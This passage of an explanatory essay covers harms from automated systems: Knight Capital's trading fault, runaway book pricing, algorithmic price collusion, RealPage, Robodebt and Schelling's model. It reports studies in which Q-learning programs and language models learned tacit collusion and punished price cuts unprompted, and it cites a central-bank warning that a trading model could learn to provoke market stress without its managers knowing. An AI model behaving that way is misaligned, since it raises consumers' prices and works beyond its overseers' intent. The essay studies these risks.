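Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 trades per order. (The press release, SEC (2013), also gives the number of orders sent as more than 4 million.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. A clerk given the same bad instruction would probably have asked why the order was never finished, and at one order every ten seconds would have made 270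 trades in that time.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior employees could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders, and the screen did not show the limit.

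Knight's staff then made the problem worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept sending orders. Human oversight helps only if the people in charge understand what is happening or can stop the machine.

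The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the firm made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones. But Knight and its shareholders bore most of the loss, and the effect on society was minor. The firm needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival, GETCO, the following year.

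### New safeguards and how they have performed

Knight broke the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but the staff had mostly checked that the existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the order software itself failed. Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under the rule and less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the firm.

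The other main safeguard is the circuit breaker, an automatic halt when prices move too far. The SEC began to act before the official report on the flash crash came out. The report contained no specific recommendations, as CNNMoney noted. From June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC extended this to more shares in September. It also banned stub quotes and set clearer rules for cancelling trades. A joint advisory committee published further proposals in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

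In 2013 US exchanges replaced the halts for single shares with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a price band that moves with the market. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, none of which had been reached on 6 May 2010. Now a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, with further halts at 13% and 20%.

Circuit breakers have had mixed results. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, although on 16 March the index still ended the day about 12% down. A circuit breaker is supposed to give people time to think, and they may still decide that shares are worth less, so the fall doesn't mean the halt failed. The rules for individual securities worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 halts, many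 in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who could not buy or sell one security found it harder to price others, so some funds traded far below the value of what they held.

Limits within firms can also fail. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order, and several share indices briefly fell. The case resembles that of the caretaker who typed 12 instead of 21. The controls greatly reduced the harm, but they let the trader dismiss warnings without reading them all. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

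These safeguards were designed mainly for programs whose rules someone could read. Central banks are now more concerned about trading models that learn. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might all take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without its managers intending or knowing it. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons criticised British authorities for waiting to see what AI would do to finance. It urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to stress-test firms against an AI-driven market shock.

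The Bank was describing a risk and had no example of such a crash. A circuit breaker would still apply to a model of this kind, because it responds to the price, whatever the reason for an order. The harder task would be finding out what the software is doing and why, which took Knight's engineers 45 minutes, because a learned strategy may have no equivalent of the 9% setting or the missing counter.

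## Pricing software that raises prices

Knight Capital and its shareholders bore most of the cost of its software error. When a shop's software sets prices too high, the customers pay, and the shop may have no reason to lower them.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he followed the listing and worked out what the sellers' software was doing. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The effect of a full round is

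0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. From a starting price of $135, such a loop needs about 51 rounds, or just over seven weeks, to pass $23 million.

Each rule was reasonable by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere. Prices keep rising whenever the two factors multiply to more than 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1% to profnath's price, the product would have been just under 1 and the price would have fallen slightly each day.

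The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's to $134.97, presumably because someone had noticed. A clerk applying the same two rules by hand would surely have stopped long before the price reached $1 million, and a maximum price in either program would also have stopped the increases.

The episode probably harmed nobody, since nobody pays $23 million for a textbook. A price that is 5% too high can do more damage because people do pay it.

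### Fixed rules that keep prices high

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, mention the fly book only to note that its price was "not an equilibrium", meaning at least one seller could have done better with a different rule. They studied sensible rules and found that these can raise prices too.

An invented example shows how. Two online chemists sell competing allergy tablets. Ignoring costs, each one's daily sales are

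sales = 240 − 10 × own price + 8 × rival's price

If both set their prices at the same time, each charges €20, sells 200 packets and takes in €4,000 a day. Neither can do better by changing only its own price. Economists call this the competitive, or Bertrand, outcome.

Now chemist B installs software that checks A's price every few minutes and resets B's price to whatever earns B the most. With these numbers the rule is

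B's price = 12 + 0.4 × A's price

Chemist A still changes its price once a week, but its manager now knows how B will respond. Previously, A lost 10 sales for every euro it added. Now B's software also adds 40 cents, which brings back 3.2 of those sales, so A loses only 6.8. A's best price rises to about €24.70, and B's software moves to about €21.90. A takes in about €4,150 a day and B about €4,790, while customers pay between 9% and 24% more.

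The chemists have not agreed on anything, and the software has not learned anything. B even undercuts A, which looks like healthy competition. The higher prices depend on A being able to predict B's response. A human manager might react slowly or change tactics, but a program applies the same formula until somebody rewrites it.

Brown and MacKay also consider a market where every seller has such software. Sellers then choose pricing formulas instead of prices, and simple linear formulas can keep prices as high as a monopolist would charge, without any threat to punish a rival. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of this research, stresses that the result requires each program to see and use the other firm's price, which is usually easy online.

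Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drug at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fast retailers made extra price changes within about two to three days of a change by a slow one. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly ones about 30% more.

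The model predicts this pattern, with the faster seller charging less, but a retailer could have low prices for many other reasons. Brown and MacKay therefore fitted a model to the data and simulated the same market with all five firms setting prices simultaneously. They estimated that the pricing software raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and cut consumer surplus (the value that buyers get beyond what they pay) by 4%, though these estimates depend on the model's accuracy.

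### Software that learns to punish price cuts

Anyone who reads Chemist B's one-line rule can predict B's price. In the best-known experiment on learned pricing, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020) put two programs in charge of two identical firms in a simulated market and, instead of writing a strategy for them, let them learn one by trial and error.

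The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices that the two firms could have charged last time, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge next. Each cell contains an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the cell that it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

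Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. For example, if a cell contains 5.00, the firm has just earned 0.30, and the best estimate in the next row is 5.20, then the cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time they experiment less and pick the price with the highest estimate more often.

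The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices. Yet in the main experiment they earned 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competing firms. The figure ranged from 70% to 90% across different learning settings. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to keep prices high or had merely failed to learn how to compete. In their market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and many pairs of programs had settled on 1.78. The researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other then lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3% to 4%, and more than 95% of such cuts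 were unprofitable. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

This is good evidence that the programs had learned tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to punish a price cut. The code contained no instruction to punish price cuts, and the strategies varied between runs of the same code.

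Critics can fairly say that the setting is artificial, and Calvano and colleagues raise several of the problems themselves:

- Learning is very slow. With typical settings the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which is about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Prices started to rise much earlier, however, and firms could train programs in advance.
- Advance training helps less than one might expect. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.
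- Real markets change. When a firm entered and left at random, the extra profit fell below 60% and many price cuts became profitable.

The choice of algorithm also affects prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research in which programs priced competitively if they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested markets with ten sellers and found high prices only when a majority used the same kind of algorithm. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), two sellers using neural networks in Calvano's market reached an average price of 1.65, which is 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 68% for a price of 1.78.

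Large language models remove some of these obstacles because they are already trained. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites two studies that test whether these models collude. Fish and colleagues (2024) had language models set prices in a market much like Calvano's and found prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. Keppo and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of collusion weakened when the models differed in how patient they were or how much data they had. Both studies were simulations with a handful of sellers, so they can't show how often this happens in real shops.

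### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. The government collects every station's prices, so researchers have excellent data and the stations' software can track rivals' current prices.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so economists had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe how they and two co-authors looked for sudden changes in four pricing patterns: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these patterns changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in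 the summer of 2017, when the software went on sale.

Better-run stations might both buy the software and earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. The economists therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands. If a brand's head office helps its stations install the software, a station may adopt it for reasons unrelated to its own manager or location.

By this method, adopting the software raised a station's margin (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%. The published study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), found this increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, margins should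 also have risen at stations without competitors.

An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), looked at markets with two stations. Margins did not change when only one station adopted pricing software, but they rose by 28%, or 2.2 cents a litre, when both did. That adds €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The increase began only about a year after both stations had the software. This delay suggests the programs were learning to avoid competition, because a fixed rule like chemist B's should take effect almost immediately.

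The draft's figures differ from the final ones partly because it used three habits instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. The effect had the same direction in both versions, but its exact size depends on how one identifies adopters. The economists also could not see whether rival stations used the same software. A single supplier that serves both stations could align their prices directly, while two unrelated programs would have to learn to do so. The economists knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm had broken the law.

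### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to Fortune (2025), the software recommends a rent every day for each available flat, and landlords do not have to follow it. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024. It alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords, included features that limited rent decreases, and aligned prices between rivals. It also alleged that RealPage had hosted meetings at which competing property managers shared sensitive information.

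Confidential data mattered in the RealPage case because high prices alone are generally legal. *Learning to Charge More* explains that US law usually permits firms to coordinate tacitly if they never communicate. It contrasts this with *Topkins*, in which people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to set them. Ordinary cartel law covers such an agreement, even when software carries it out. RealPage's landlords fell somewhere between these cases. They may never have spoken to one another about a particular rent, but they gave data to the same company and received recommendations based on everyone's data.

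President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software cost tenants an average of $70 a month in flats whose landlords used it, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. That implies about 4.5 million flats. The estimate relies on a model of what rents would have been if landlords had set them independently, so it is much less certain than a count of overcharged tenants would be. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord told RealPage it had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. But rents can rise for other reasons, and prosecutors choose examples that support their case.

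RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. This is possible, because a landlord with better information can cut the rent on an empty flat sooner, and software that fills more flats increases the supply that tenants can rent. Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 study of American apartment buildings found signs of both these benefits and coordination. The features that limited rent decreases are harder to defend on these grounds, since lowering the rent would help fill an empty flat.

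The two sides announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on such data only when it is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited price decreases or aligned prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Real Estate News (2025) reports that the company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, called it a "sham settlement" because landlords could still fix prices using public data.

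A judge has since approved the deal, according to WSOC-TV. Prosecutors also pursued the landlords. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 flats, settled with the federal government and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reports. That is less than $9 per flat, though Greystar did not necessarily use the software in all of them. A judge approved LivCor's $7 million settlement with nine states in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains the proposed judgment that the government filed against another landlord, Willow Bridge, in July 2026.

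Some states have gone further than the settlement. New York passed a law in October 2025 that bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners, and RealPage sued to block it on free-speech grounds. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and also prohibits pressuring a business into accepting the algorithm's price. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

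### Who gains, and whose decisions mattered

Sellers gain from these price rises, including some that never bought the software. Chemist A earned more after its rival automated. Buyers lose, usually by small amounts they cannot see. A driver will hardly notice an extra €1.10 a tank, but an extra $70 a month in rent is $840 a year, which is a lot for a tenant on a low income. The harm can last for years because no price looks strange enough for anyone to check.

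Software firms decide what data their programs may use, whether competitors get recommendations from the same model, and whether prices fall less easily than they rise. The settlement now requires RealPage to leave out competitors' confidential data, which it could have done from the start. Sellers decide whether to install the software and how closely to watch it. Software developers cited by Clark and Ershov say a large majority of their customers let the software set prices without human intervention.

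Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts. This test would catch the strategies in Calvano's experiment but miss chemist B's rule, which involves no punishment. It would also miss the learning programs described in *Learning to Charge More*, which get stuck at high prices without punishment. Regulators would probably have to look at the resulting prices too, or restrict the information about rivals that programs can use.

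Human oversight by the seller is unlikely to solve the problem. A landlord can reject a recommended rent increase, but has little reason to if competing landlords are receiving similar advice.

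## Australia's automated welfare debts

A tenant who thinks the recommended rent is too high can look for another flat, but someone on benefits cannot choose a different government. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had been fully entitled to the money. The scheme had several official names but became known as Robodebt. (All amounts below are in Australian dollars.)

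Robodebt's software compared two sets of government records using rules that people had written. The lawyer Raymond Sun noted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it technically wasn't AI.

### How averaging created debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office may know only what an employer paid them over a whole tax year, which runs from July to June. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how Robodebt bridged that gap:

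1. Take the person's pay for the year from tax office records.
2. Divide it evenly across the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Invite the person to explain any difference.
5. If they can't, treat the difference as undeclared income and demand repayment of the benefits it would have cost them.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in a warehouse between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she draws benefits and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

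To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn $100 without losing any of it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. If she had really earned $1,000, she would have been due

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

The software therefore concludes that she received $450 too much each fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty brings the demand to $6,435. In fact she owes nothing. (Averaging also halves her earnings for July to December, but she claimed no benefits then, so this does not reduce the debt.)

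Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The result also depended on the dates the employer gave. If the warehouse had told the tax office that she worked from July to December, the software could have spread her pay over those months alone and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

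Some errors were ordinary faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same pay twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But when the software averaged income, it divided the numbers correctly, as its designers intended.

### What staff used to check

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only prompted staff to investigate. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, listed Robodebt's changes in its 2023 report. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the report's overview.

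| | Earlier checks | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year | About 20,000 a week from September 2016 |
| Which cases | Those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments in the first three tax years covered |
| Who found the evidence | Staff read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer | The recipient had to disprove the tax office figure |
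| Use of averaging | Limited, and often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient gave no acceptable alternative |
| Period covered | Annual reviews | Several years at once, going back about five years |

The government was proud of the increase. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a November 2016 press release in which Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, announced that the new system was raising $4.5 million in debts a day.

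The larger number of cases also made the average case weaker. Staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files from each of those years, so they had probably found most of the money people owed. A mismatch in one of the remaining files was more likely to have an innocent explanation or to involve a small amount.

Shifting the burden of proof to recipients mattered just as much. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department now asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, and some employers had gone out of business. Staff left their division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

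In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people responded. At that rate, sending 20,000 notices a week would leave about 12,000 people a week who had not replied, and the software would average their income by default. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and their total pay for the year, and those who confirmed because the figures were correct could still receive a debt based on the average. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

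### How many people and how much money

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court's decision on the victims' class action, gives these totals:

- The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each.
- It collected about $751 million of this from about 381,000 people, or roughly $1,970 each.

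About one Australian in 60 therefore received an unlawful demand. A proper calculation would have shown that some of them did owe money, usually less than the government had collected but occasionally as much. The totals therefore include some money that people were not entitled to keep, although the government had no legal basis to claim it in the way it did.

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the remaining debts. The Royal Commission puts the refunds at $746 million, slightly below the court's figure for the amount collected. On the four measures of size used for the other cases, Robodebt affected many people, involved a lot of money and lasted more than four years, but its direct financial effect was largely reversible.

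The personal effects were much harder to reverse. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) that the government took $11,500 from her bank account in 2017 without warning. A refund three years later does not make up for what a family went without in the meantime. Other people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the Royal Commission heard from bereaved mothers, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. Suicide usually has more than one cause, so this evidence does not give a reliable number of deaths caused by the debts. Under the court-approved settlement, people close to someone who died can receive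 compensation if a debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

The scheme also failed financially. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. It instead cost about $565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). A later settlement of up to $548.5 million would take the total above $1.1 billion.

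### The warnings people ignored

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, argues in the university's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that people misjudged what the machine could do, and that the machine itself did not fail. She compares this to giving a job to an underqualified employee. The Royal Commission's findings are harsher, because officials knew before the scheme began that averaging might be unlawful.

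The Department of Human Services paid benefits and devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy, and in late 2014 its lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, was advised in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop it further.

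By 3 March the proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. According to the Royal Commission, an honest proposal would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, which would certainly have met opposition.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew the plan still relied on averaging. It concluded that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed within weeks.

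The government had another clear opportunity to stop in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister in December 2016 to explain why averaging produced them. The department paused the online system in January to fix some of its problems, but kept using averaging. Tudge used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of his power. Both he and Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022, have rejected the commission's criticism of them.

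By late January 2017, the online system had given averaged debts to 99,404 people, less than a quarter of the eventual 433,000. Some of the others had received debts from an earlier version run by staff, but abandoning the scheme then would still have spared a very large number of people.

Several outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reported in April 2017 that the system's debts were accurate based on the information available. Officials had misled him about the earlier legal advice. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The department corrected those cases but neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 the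 law firm Clayton Utz drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

In 2019 two recipients took the government to court. The government recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end her case, but it also consulted the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers. In September he advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The minister announced the end of the practice in November, about five years after the first legal warning.

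### What the software added

All this supports the view that people caused the harm, but critics of automation can reply that the same people could not have harmed nearly as many others without software. Staff reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to get through the first 866,857 cases, while the software, at 20,000 a week, could send the notices in 43 weeks. Over the scheme's four years and four months, staff would have reviewed about 87,000 files at the old rate, and they would not have found a debt in every one.

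Automation also made the policy attractive, because the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the Royal Commission treated the decision to remove human intervention as a key factor in what went wrong.

On the other hand, staff applied almost the same rule when they ran the scheme by hand in 2015. If a recipient did not respond, they also relied on the tax office figure. The old system had protected people because its staff investigated each case and could ask an employer for details, and a clerk with instructions not to investigate would have been little better than the software. (How much human review improves automated decisions in general is a separate question.)

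The software saved less labour than the government had planned, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. A determined government could perhaps have hired enough clerks to send every notice by hand, but the cost would have been obvious from the start, and cabinet might well have refused to pay it. The software therefore contributed mainly by making a bad policy look cheap and then applying it very quickly.

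Robodebt is strong evidence that a machine can do large-scale harm without consciousness, because dividing by 26 requires none. The evidence that people helped cause the harm is equally strong. The Royal Commission could name the people who received the warnings, and several of them could have stopped the scheme or made it much smaller.

Two other scandals share many of Robodebt's features. Michigan used a computer system to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Like Robodebt, the system sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks, and it could treat a missed reply as evidence of guilt. Penalties could reach four times the amount claimed. A state review later found that about 93% of more than 22,000 fully automated decisions were wrong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits,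 often the full amount for a year because of a small mistake in their paperwork. Software trained on past cases helped select applications for inspection, and it treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. But officials made the decisions, and for years the highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment, so automation explains less of the harm than it does in Michigan or Australia. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In all three countries, the authorities made people prove their innocence without clearly telling them what they were accused of, and continued long after the first complaints.

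### Who has answered for it

The victims' class action first ended in a settlement of about $112 million, or less than $300 for each of 381,000 people on top of their refunds, which the court approved in 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, which gave the victims grounds to claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. If the victims prove this, and that the officials also knew or recklessly ignored that people were likely to be harmed, it is misfeasance in public office, a much more serious allegation than negligence.

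The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and $60 million to administer the payments. Most people can choose between a fixed sum of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which may pay more but requires evidence. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the government stopped averaging.

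Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission referred to it, then opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026, it announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

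The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it did not think there was enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It can force witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that this helps the commission find out what happened but makes it harder to punish anyone for it.

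The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the decisions that allowed the scheme to go ahead. It recommended that cabinet proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that point, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman.

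Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework in which agencies would tell people when they use automation, give them a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rule would have been a safeguard against Robodebt, since anyone who has had a seasonal job could see that dividing annual pay by 26 doesn't show what a person earned in each fortnight.

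The government closed its public consultation in January 2025 but by November 2026 had still not said when it would publish draft legislation, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news agency report. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced her own bill in September to require notice, reasons and a right of review. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law scholar Terry Carney thinks the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons governments adopt such schemes.

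Tin Tức also describes a newer system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the Australian government uses to decide how much home care older people receive. The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, says the tool often underestimates what people need. Human assessors take part, but they are not allowed to correct the result.

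## Simulated societies and simple bots in human groups

Officials made so many of the decisions behind Robodebt that it is hard to say how much of the damage the averaging rule itself caused. Researchers can isolate a rule by simulating a society whose members do nothing except follow it. A few lines of code determine everything these members do, so researchers don't need to ask whether they have experiences or hidden motives.

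### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known simulation of this kind around 1970. *Segregation with Social Linkages* (2020) quotes his reason for doing so: "My ultimate concern of course is segregation by color in the United States". A common version works like this:

1. Scatter agents of two colours at random over a grid, leaving some squares empty.
2. For each agent, work out what share of its neighbours, on the eight surrounding squares, have the same colour as the agent.
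3. If that share is below a threshold, such as 30%, move the agent to an empty square.
4. Repeat until no agent has to move.

Saying that these agents "want" at least 30% similar neighbours, as people usually do, is only shorthand for step 3. An agent with eight neighbours stays where it is even if only three share its colour, yet the grid still separates into blocks of each colour. In the version supplied with NetLogo, a popular program for building such simulations, agents start with about 50% similar neighbours on average and end with about 70%.

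If only two of a blue agent's eight neighbours are blue, its share is 25%, which is below the threshold, so it moves away. One of those two neighbours had enough blue neighbours with three out of eight, but now has two out of seven, or 29%. It moves too, which may push others below the threshold. Both agents may also move next to red agents, leaving those agents with too small a share of red neighbours. The moves stop once every agent has enough similar neighbours. Because the rule sets a minimum share but no maximum, agents surrounded entirely by their own colour never move, and blocks of one colour stay together once they form.

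Schelling did not fit the model to any particular city. According to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), he meant it as a counter-example to the idea that severe segregation must result from strong prejudice, and it led some local policymakers in Chicago to focus less on prejudice. But a counter-example shows only that severe segregation can arise without strong prejudice. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2009) lists factors that critics say the model omits, including institutions, income differences and the social structure of cities. If banks refuse mortgages to black families in certain districts, the resulting map could look much like Schelling's grid for a different reason.

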